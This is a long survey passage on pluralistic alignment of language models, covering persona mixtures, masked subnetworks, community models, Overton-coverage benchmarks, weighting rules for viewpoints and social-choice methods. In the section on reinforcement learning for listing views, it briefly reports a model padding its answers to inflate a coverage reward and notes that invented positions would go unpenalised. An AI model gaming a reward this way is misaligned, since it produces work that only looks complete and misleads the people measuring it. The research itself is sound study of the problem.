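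Here x is the request and y is the reply. The weight πₖ is the chance of choosing persona k, and Ωₖⱼ is the chance of pairing that persona with example j. Both depend on the request. If the persona of a worried parent has a weight of 0.3 for a question about marijuana, and one letter has a weight of 0.2 for that persona, the system uses this pair for 6 per cent of its replies to the question.

A small network learns the weights by maximizing the probability of the collected human texts, without needing a record of which persona wrote which text. To reduce the computation needed for training, the system evaluates only the most promising pairs for each text. It also leaves that text out of the list of examples so that the model cannot copy it.

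The researchers tested the method on news articles and on film and restaurant reviews, but not on opinion surveys. Its MAUVE scores, which compare the distributions of generated and human text, were between 0.83 and 0.87, while the best alternative on each collection scored between 0.61 and 0.77. The method keeps the speakers separate, but because its weights are fitted to the collected text, someone who writes fifty reviews influences the weights more than someone who writes one.

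### Persona subnetworks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use a single model, but switch off some of its weights for each persona. They run a small set of examples of the persona through the model and score each weight by its size multiplied by the average strength of the signal reaching it. They keep the highest-scoring weights in each row and set the rest to zero.

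Suppose two weights have sizes of 0.5 and 0.2, and the signals reaching them average 0.1 and 1.0 for a cautious persona. Multiplying size by signal gives scores of 0.05 and 0.20, so the method keeps the smaller weight. For a bold persona with the signals swapped, it would keep the larger one. The list of kept weights, called a mask, takes minutes to compute and requires no training. For opposed personas, a second version of the method favours weights whose signals differ most between the two.

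On questions about seeking power, Llama-3-8B matched the intended persona 45.5 per cent of the time with a prompt, 60.5 per cent with the best mask and 69.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Masks also had trouble separating similar personas. In tests based on Myers–Briggs personality types, the masks for opposite ends of a dimension differed in only 0.75 to 1.34 per cent of their entries on average, and some switches between neighbouring types failed. The other tests involved fictional characters and traits such as wealth-seeking, and none of the tests shows that a model contains a separate subnetwork for each side of a political question.

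### One model or several

| Approach | Setting it up | Producing an answer | Adding a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community models | Fine-tune a small model on each community's text | Several models comment, then a larger one responds | Collect the community's text and train another model |
| VISPA | Write contrasting examples and train a detector for each value | One model writes six steered comments, then a larger one responds | Write examples for another value |
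| Mixture of Personas | Train a small network to choose prompts | One model replies once | Write a persona, add examples and relearn the weights |
| Persona subnetworks | Compute a mask from a few dozen examples | One masked model replies | Compute another mask, if the model already knows the persona |

Feng and colleagues estimate that six 7B models add about 10 per cent to the computation of a 405B model. The proportional increase is far larger with a 13B model, because the six together have more than three times as many parameters. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to run the larger model once for each comment in the averaging mode. VISPA may also require substantial computation. On older graphics processors, it took 44 to 53 seconds to select values and write the comments for one question.

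Community models are the easiest to inspect. A reviewer can read each model's training text and the comment the model produced, then check whether the final answer used that comment. A reviewer can also see which persona and example Mixture of Personas selected, but it is harder to explain why the network selected them.

A mask identifies particular weights but not what they do. Ye and colleagues tried to find out by restoring one layer at a time in a model masked to behave as an introverted, "feeling" type. Restoring one late component moved the model's answers partly back towards the unmasked model's type. Restoring an early one made the model more "thinking", which looks more like general disruption than a return to the original persona, because both the masked and unmasked models were "feeling" types.

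Separate models have a clear advantage for adding a voice because fine-tuning can teach a model things that its pretraining text lacked. A mask can only remove weights, and prompts and steering rely mostly on what the model has already learned. If the model has learned a lot about a community, prompted roles are probably good enough for a first attempt, since they came close to the fine-tuned models on health questions. A separate model makes more sense for a community that the general model has learned little about and that can supply its own text.

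### When a community model misrepresents its community

Jo objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its population well, "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". Feng and colleagues tested the combined system, but did not compare each community model with the opinions of its own community. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) similarly object that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated measures or expert annotators instead of the experience of users and their communities.

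Evidence from prompted models suggests that a model can give a plausible overall profile of a community while getting many individual reactions wrong. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked two recent Gemini models to write comments on 2020 news about COVID-19 for 207 Reddit communities. Naming the community made each model's overall mix of attitudes more realistic. It helped much less with reactions to particular articles, where the share of comments with the right attitude went from 63 to 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 59 to 63 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose for some communities and fell for others. Fine-tuned models might do better, but they would need to pass the same kind of test.

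A model that represents a community accurately can also be harmful. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, trained models on online communities about dieting and body image, then gave the models a questionnaire about eating disorders. The answers revealed unhealthy beliefs and distinguished communities with different levels of risk. Such a model is useful to a public health researcher, but it would be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder to take its advice.

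Prolific writers can dominate a community's model just as they dominate a general one. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, 10 write 20 posts each and 90 write one each. The 10 supply 69 per cent of the posts. If 70 per cent of their posts and 20 per cent of everyone else's call for a marijuana ban, the model learns from posts of which 54 per cent call for a ban, although only 25 per cent of members do. Weighting the model by the community's population would not fix this, because the error is within the model.

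The rules for choosing members also matter. CommunityLM classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. These rules excluded about three-quarters of the roughly one million active users in the sample, including everyone who followed politicians from both parties. Even so, the models did not represent typical partisans perfectly. Both rated Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, very highly, which Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter.

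### People between the models and people outside them

Many people belong to several communities. Covering every combination of three political leanings, four age groups, five religions and six regions would require 360 models, many with very little training text. Averaging existing models is a poor substitute. If a model of young people produces answers supporting legalisation 70 per cent of the time and a model of rural people does so 50 per cent of the time, every average lies between those figures, but support among young rural people could be 40 or 80 per cent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such intersecting communities pose a challenge.

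A community with no model is harder to represent. In the marijuana example, the highest probability of a ban after any comment is 22 per cent, so no choice of weights can produce a higher average. If 35 per cent of a town wants a ban, the system's total variation distance from the town's opinions will be at least 0.13. In the other modes, the larger model might supply the missing argument from its own training, as it did with about a third of the sentences in Feng and colleagues' Overton responses. Otherwise someone must notice the gap, find text by people who hold the view, and train another model.

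## Putting several viewpoints into one answer

Most people who ask a chatbot about marijuana law don't name a persona or a community. They get one reply, and they never see the views it leaves out. Under Overton pluralism, that reply should set out the range of reasonable views. The reply can fail by omitting views that people hold or by adding positions that nobody supports.

### Coverage and validity

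A view is supported if people in the reference population hold it. Coverage is the share of supported views that appear in an answer, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are supported. Suppose people hold four views on a drug's legal status: full legalisation, medical use only, no legal sale but no punishment for users, and a ban. If an answer lists the first three and two others that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/4 (0.75) and its validity is 3/5 (0.60).

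Validity and coverage are each easy to raise alone. An answer that argues only for full legalisation, one of the four supported positions, has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. An answer that lists twenty positions, including all four supported ones, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.20.

Paraphrases can also distort the count. Suppose the five-view answer repeats full legalisation as "treat it like alcohol" and medical use as "leave it to doctors". Counting these as separate views gives five supported items out of seven, which raises validity to 0.71 even though the answer contains no new view. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates and checking automated judges against people. Language models are unreliable at this kind of counting, and in tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026) they overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained.

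Someone must also decide whose views go on the reference list. The range of reasonable views on marijuana probably differs between Singapore and Amsterdam, but all four studies of Overton pluralism that Wu and Bodhwani classified used one list for a whole population.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether an answer included their own view. Their test, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three questions.

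For each question, participants wrote their own opinion and then read answers from eight models. They rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm used these votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

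Participants fell into six groups on a question about gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the groups, including the 61 per cent of participants who wanted stricter laws, so it scored 0.33, or 0.66 when the groups were weighted by size. The other seven models covered none of the six.

The table shows average scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by group size | Political questions | Everyday questions |
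|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Counting a group as covered if any of the eight models satisfied it gives an unweighted score of 0.69, so nearly a third of viewpoints had no adequate answer from any model. The models' ranking depends heavily on the subject, with DeepSeek V3 coming first on everyday questions and last on political ones.

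The unweighted scores make the models look worse than they are, because some of the "viewpoints" belong to a single person. About 60 people answered each question, and one question produced 19 groups. On gay conversion therapy, the published shares imply that at least 11 of the 13 groups had one member. Three models satisfied groups that together included 82 per cent of participants on that question, yet scored only 0.15. A perfect score would require satisfying every one-person group. The weighted score avoids this problem, but a model can do well on it without satisfying any of the small groups.

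The ratings also reflect how well an answer represents a view, as well as whether it includes the view at all. Someone who wants a ban may give a low rating to an answer that states the case for one in a sentence and then spends three paragraphs rebutting it. That low rating is useful because the answer does represent the view badly. But OvertonBench does not measure validity, so including positions that no participant holds does not lower an answer's score.

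An answer can seem neutral without being pluralistic, as when a vague, centrist paragraph seems fair to both parties but represents the views of neither. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores on the political questions with an earlier study of perceived political slant, and found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). They suggest a possible trade-off, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

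Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how each participant would rate the political answers, so that newer models could be scored without recruiting more people. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. The predictions were off by 0.66 rating points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. The predicted ratings put the original models in much the same order as the human ratings had, but gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33 instead of 0.23. None of the models in either group is newer than 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current assistants.

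Coverage can also change during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's replies into separate claims and checks how many of them a model includes in its answer. Models included fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. A person who mentions supporting legalisation may therefore read fewer arguments against it.

Some views may be missing from an answer because the model won't argue for them. Most of the models audited in *POW* (2025) refused or were unable to argue for left- or right-wing authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. But the range of positions that Meta's Llama models argued for widened with each generation from version 2 to version 4.

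### Training a model to list more views

A developer can train a model to set out several views without being asked. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Their data pair everyday situations with views that a language model wrote and people then reviewed. The trained model first lists its perspectives one by one, then summarises them for the reader. Its reward is roughly

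1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

although the researchers award the first two parts in steps. Uniqueness is the number of distinct views divided by the number listed. The format score rewards a consistent layout and falls if lines are nearly identical.

The method accounts for duplicates when measuring both coverage and uniqueness, because they could earn a model undeserved credit. For coverage, a small model measures how similar each listed view is to each reference view. The method pairs a listed view with a reference view only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity exceeds a threshold. It then removes both from further matching, so "Legalise it fully" and "treat it like alcohol" can't both earn credit for the same reference view. For uniqueness, the method merges listed views that are too similar and counts those that remain.

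In our five-view answer, a coverage of 0.75 earns about 1.13 points. Uniqueness adds 0.30 if all five views are distinct, and 0.24 if two of them are paraphrases. The two views that nobody holds do not lower the score, because the reward has no term for validity. A model could add ten invented positions and keep its full score as long as they were all different.

Fu and colleagues tested the result by using a separate model to estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each answer expressed the reference views.

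| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several views | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 |
| Modular Pluralism, summarising its community models' comments | 39.2 |

The small trained models beat a far larger one here, but the test views came from the same collection as the training views. The models were also tested on unfamiliar questions from OvertonBench, which an automated judge scored with a modified method. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.34 to 0.43, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. The advantage over the larger model disappeared on these questions, so part of it probably came from learning what qualifies as a view in the training collection.

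Both safeguards against duplicates mattered. For situations with five reference views, Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 with one-to-one matching and 39.4 without it. Removing the uniqueness reward hardly changed the score, but the answers kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model padding its answers to increase coverage. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the score to 43.7. Even the best version's score fell to 42.3 with ten reference views.

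### How rarer views get lost

A model can mention almost everything people mention and still express few of their perspectives. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared model-written reviews of 100 books with readers' reviews on Goodreads. They grouped similar sentences into "aspects", such as comments on how long an author takes to write, then sorted whole reviews into five groups by their mix of aspects.

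When writing as a variety of personas, a small Gemini 2.5 model mentioned 98 per cent of the readers' aspects at least once, up from 72 per cent with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4.1 mini reached 66 per cent. The rarer aspects still appeared less often than in readers' reviews. The gap between models and readers was much larger for whole reviews. A separate sample of readers' reviews covered 98 per cent of the five groups on average, while Gemini's covered 34 per cent and no model's covered more than 52 per cent.

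Answers about marijuana could fail in the same way. A model might mention policing, tax revenue, pain relief and teenagers' health, and always combine them into a case for regulated sale. It would get full marks on a checklist of considerations, even though it never made the case for a ban. Majer and colleagues measured a model's range across many reviews, and a person who reads one reply sees less of it. They also chose the number of groups, and a different number would change the percentages.

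Public consultations have a related problem, because officials may read a summary instead of the thousands of comments behind it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing their lives. Participants also said whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Language models summarised each set of opinions, and a smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

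Every summarising model represented self-described minorities less well than other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. For comparison, the best and worst of 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score on the study's wider set of questions.

People who feel outnumbered may not hold unusual opinions. One self-described minority participant wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, as many others had. The researchers therefore used a second definition, which selected opinions whose meaning was unusual among those with a similar stance or topic. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, though the two definitions selected mostly different people. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001 to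 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

The scoring model is the weakest part of this evidence. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and it might itself detect common opinions more easily than unusual ones. Still, the study shows why an average score is not enough. If the score is 0.60 for 90 per cent of people and 0.52 for the other 10 per cent, the average is 0.592. Raising the lower score to 0.60 would add only 0.008 to the average, so a developer who tracks only the average has little reason to close the gap.

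### One summary or several voices

A chatbot could show several speakers on the screen instead of merging their views into one text. Ghosh and colleagues propose these multi-persona interfaces because a single confident voice makes an answer look finished and gives readers little reason to compare positions. The same model can write all the voices, which may appear side by side, in turn, or after a main answer when the reader asks for dissent.

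Separate voices make it harder to blend positions, because each keeps its own text and label. A missing position may also be easier to notice among labelled speakers than in a single paragraph. But the labels have to correspond to viewpoints. The mock-up by Ghosh and colleagues shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. All four could favour full legalisation, in which case the screen would look diverse but cover only one position.

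The number of voices is also limited. Ghosh and colleagues note that role-playing games usually keep three to five characters active, because players can follow only so many. OvertonBench's political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, so a screen with five speakers would have to merge some views or leave them out. If users choose the speakers, they may invite only those whose disagreement they find comfortable.

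Several voices can also put more pressure on the reader. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated participants were more easily swayed. If all the voices lean the same way, readers could mistake one view for a consensus.

Ghosh and colleagues present no new user data and call for direct comparisons with single-voice chatbots. A useful comparison would include a third option, a single answer with a labelled paragraph for each position, which might keep disagreement just as visible with less to read. The advantage of separate voices is plausible but will remain unproven until someone tests whether readers can recall the minority position and explain its reasons.

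### What developers ask of their assistants

Some developers publish rules that affect whether an assistant sets out several views by default. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. The first version's defaults, listed in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind.

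A later version of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on openness. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains its principle of intellectual freedom, under which AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also described refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda.

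Meta's stated aim for Llama 4, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote, was that the model should be able to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others.

Objectivity is mostly about tone and accuracy, intellectual freedom is about which subjects the assistant will discuss, and "both sides" is about how many positions it presents. An assistant could follow any of these principles and still have low coverage. On marijuana, it could argue for full legalisation and for a ban but omit the view, held by a third of Americans, that only medical use should be legal. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.38 overall on OvertonBench, no better than the older Llama 3.3, which scored 0.40.

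## How much weight each viewpoint should get

Keeping viewpoints distinct does not determine how often each should appear. In the marijuana example for Modular Pluralism, the same six community models produced a 60/30/10 split with equal weights and a 51/35/14 split when the right-leaning models had more weight. The models' training does not establish which split is better, so someone has to choose a rule for weighting the models.

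### Five rules on one example

Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want marijuana fully legal, 30 per cent want medical use only and 10 per cent want a ban. Supporters of full legalisation write far more than the others, so the three views make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the town's text on the subject. The table shows how often a model would express each view under five rules, with two versions of the last.

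| Rule | Fully legal | Medical only | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus share | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Population share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Flattened corpus share | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| Worst-served group, if people value only their own view | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Worst-served group, if people also value a neighbouring view | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Pretraining tends towards corpus share if nobody intervenes. Population share requires a survey, and equal weight requires only a list of views. Flattening raises each share p to a power a between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

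weight of view i = pᵢᵃ / Σ pⱼᵃ

The table uses a power of one half. The square roots of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. A power of 1 would leave the shares unchanged, and a power of 0 would make them equal. Flattening happens to bring the ban close to its population share here, but the formula doesn't use population data and would raise the ban to 7 per cent even if only one resident in a thousand wanted one.

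The last rule picks the mix of answers that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If people value only answers that express their own view, the best mix gives each view a third of the answers. But if people score their own view 1, a neighbouring view 0.6 and the opposite view 0, equal weights give legalisers and prohibitionists an average of 0.53 each, while a model that always argues for medical use gives them 0.60. The rule can therefore protect a small group's satisfaction by removing that group's view from the answers.

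### Borrowing a rule from multilingual training

The flattening rule comes from models that handle many languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) shows why developers want it by describing a training set for eleven languages of Southeast Asia, including English, in which sampling by word count would have made 94.3 per cent of the text English. *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance in Multilingual Tokenizer* (2022) traces the rule to multilingual BERT, an early model of this kind, and reports that developers usually set the power between 0.2 and 0.7. Many researchers write the power as 1/τ and call τ the temperature, as *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) does.

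Giving one language more weight means giving the others less. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports a test of two sampling temperatures, equivalent to raising each language's share of the data to a power of about 0.7 or 0.3. The stronger flattening, 0.3, lowered perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 on a language with little text but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 on a language with plenty. The developers cared more about the larger languages, so they decided against flattening.

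Equal weights can also repeat rare text too often. If the town's corpus has 1,000 documents, only 10 call for a ban, and training on 1,000 documents with equal weights would repeat each of those 10 about 33 times. A model may then memorise them instead of learning the view. *UniMax* (2023) warns that no single temperature is guaranteed to balance the larger languages without overfitting the rarest, so it divides the training budget as evenly as possible while capping repeats. With a cap of four, and counting repeats, the ban gets 40 documents, medical use gets 360 and legalisation gets 600.

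Viewpoints are harder to reweight than languages because documents are rarely labelled by viewpoint. Software can identify the language of most pages, but the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used recognised only 59 per cent of left-leaning news articles. Even a low error rate can badly distort the sample of a rare view. If a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the 900 legalisation documents as calls for a ban, it adds 9 false examples to the 10 real ones. Flattening would then give extra weight to a group in which almost half the documents are mislabelled. A page can also contain several viewpoints, and people may disagree about how many there are.

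### When one camp becomes two

The number of viewpoints matters most under equal weighting. If supporters and opponents of marijuana form two camps, each gets half of the answers. If an analyst then splits the opponents into those who object on health grounds and those who object on moral grounds, each of the three camps gets a third. The opponents' total rises from one half to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani give this sensitivity as a reason not to treat equal weights as neutral.

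Flattening has a milder form of the same flaw. With a power of one half, splitting one of two equal camps into equal halves raises that camp's total weight from 50 to 59 per cent. Corpus and population shares don't have this flaw, because the two halves still add up to the original share.

Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and some voting rules penalise them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52 per cent for a Chinese one and 48 per cent for an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split into 26 per cent for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins.

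Clones can also change what a model learns from human ratings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that sampled answers often include many paraphrases of one position, and that standard reward learning is sensitive to their number because it ranks answers by Borda count. Among the earlier hundred raters, medical use scored 0.65 and legalisation 0.60. If we add two paraphrases of the legalisation answer and count comparisons between paraphrases as ties, medical use falls to 0.525 and each legalisation answer scores 0.55, so legalisation now wins.

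Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer based on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. Three paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer, and medical use wins again. But somebody still has to decide which answers are close, because a voter may see "legalise it" and "treat it like alcohol" as one position while a tax official sees two.

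### A correct total with the groups reversed

Population share avoids the cloning problem, and a survey can test it. But a model can match the total while getting every group wrong. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, members of one group choose option A 80 per cent of the time and members of the other choose it 20 per cent of the time, but the model swaps the two rates. The errors cancel only because the groups are equal in size. In a town where the first group makes up 70 per cent of residents, 62 per cent of people choose A, but the model predicts 38 per cent. A model that closely matches a national poll may therefore still be wrong about a particular town.

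When researchers average a model's errors across groups, they choose how much weight each group gets. Suppose a survey covers groups of 900, 90 and 10 people, and the model's total variation distances from them are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. The average is 0.06 if every person counts equally and 0.25 if every group does, while the worst-served group is at 0.60. Wu and Bodhwani say that researchers should use an average that suits their claim and report the uncertainty for small groups. With 10 respondents, a measured share of 50 per cent has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so part of the 0.60 may be due to chance.

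### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the fifth rule into reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their objective is to find the model π that maximises

minᵤ (average reward for group u) − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

The groups need no labels, but the researchers must choose the number of groups. The method gives each group its own reward model and assigns each rater to the one that best fits their choices. It then refits each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During training, the method adjusts the language model towards the preferences of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

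A single reward model can fail a minority. In an experiment with equal numbers of simulated raters from two groups, a single model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices but only 42 per cent of the second's, which is worse than chance.

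The researchers then compared trained models with the original one, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of groups. After training on the ten-to-one reward, the model's answers won 55 per cent of comparisons judged by the larger group's preferences and 45 per cent of those judged by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57 per cent for both. But its reward models seem to have learned from an even mix of raters, so a fairer comparison is with a model trained on a single reward from an even mix, which won 55 and 53 per cent respectively. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, and each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

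The preferences in these tests were also easier to reconcile than political ones, since a letter cannot call for both legalisation and a ban. In an experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can be both.

A deeper difficulty is that identifying the worst-served group requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that collecting one comparison from each person cannot reveal this, but two can be enough under mild assumptions about how preferences vary.

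Asking people to rate their satisfaction gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, that rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, though the median stays at 6. The incentive would be stronger under a rule that serves the least satisfied group, since a group that reports zeros would get most of the training.

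### Should a common view count for more?

One argument for weighting viewpoints by their share of the population is that it shows readers how common each view is. A reader who sees three positions treated equally may conclude that they have equal support. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and a model that estimates public opinion has to keep the real shares.

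Agreement can also be evidence about facts, as Conitzer and colleagues note, citing research on "epistemic democracy". If 101 people judge a factual question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. This gives little support to weighting viewpoints by their share of the corpus, because copies of a text are not independent judgements. If one of those people wrote an article and a hundred websites copied it, the apparent majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

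The case for giving minorities more than their share of weight is strongest when they notice things others miss. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, report that South Asian women were 53 per cent less likely than White men to rate a chatbot conversation as safe. A majority vote among raters can hide such a difference. In simulations, deliberately recruiting raters from groups with distinctive views helped find more of the safety problems that minority groups had flagged, without reducing overall precision. This supports giving minorities extra weight when looking for problems, but it doesn't show that a minority's opinion on drug policy, for example, should appear more often than people hold it.

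A rare view may also be rare because it is false. All five rules depend only on numbers or satisfaction, so they treat the belief that vaccines contain tracking chips the same as a preference for a marijuana ban if 1 per cent of people hold each. Equal weighting does the most damage here because it gives a baseless claim as much space as the evidence against it. Proportional rules help little when a harmful view is common, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the answers to reasonable ones.

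Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish questions with several reasonable answers from those with a correct one. They warn that a badly drawn range of reasonable views would create what journalists call "false balance", where a settled question is presented as an open debate. But they count an answer as reasonable if enough people agree with it, so a popular falsehood can qualify. It is safer to treat the claims within an answer separately. A reply on marijuana could present several policies fairly while stating plainly what research has found about the drug's effects.

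Whoever decides which views to include has more power than whoever sets the weights, because an excluded view gets zero weight under every rule. Davani and Prabhakaran suggest that some universal baseline, such as human rights, may be desirable. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system meant to improve the information in a debate could unfairly silence minority views. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion would at least let people contest it.

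Weighting by group also risks the stereotyping that Sorensen and colleagues associate with broad labels. If a developer reserves a tenth of the answers for "the rural view", the model has to invent one position for people who disagree with each other. Wu and Bodhwani add that a faithful model should preserve agreement between groups as well as disagreement, and recommend testing it on questions that groups answer alike. Weighting by position avoids some of the stereotyping, because an answer can present the case for a ban without attributing it to rural people.

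### Votes instead of fixed weights

Conitzer and colleagues propose giving people votes instead of assigning weights to viewpoints. In one proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before reward learning. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate many candidate answers, and the system returns the winner of this simulated election. A rule that selects several winners could choose three answers for the reply to list, which is close to Overton pluralism.

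The choice of voting rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the results form a cycle. The results form a cycle here because most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

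A voting rule can also return probabilities. A *maximal lottery*, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, is a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. For these 23 voters it gives A, B and C about 27, 64 and 9 per cent. All three answers get some probability only because the majorities form a cycle. If 60 per cent of voters prefer one answer to every alternative, that answer gets all of the probability, as it would under majority answering. Giving every person an equal vote therefore doesn't guarantee that every viewpoint appears.

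### The search for common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to find one statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants wrote their opinions privately. One language model drafted candidate statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

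Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared numerical representations of the texts to estimate how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. Although no one had set a weight, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, close to minorities' average share of a group (29 per cent), and 0.36 after the criticism.

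An average of 0.36 does not guarantee that the minority in any particular group is protected. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51 per cent prefer the insulting statement, it wins, because the Schulze method is resistant to clones and so treats the 99 neutral statements as one option.

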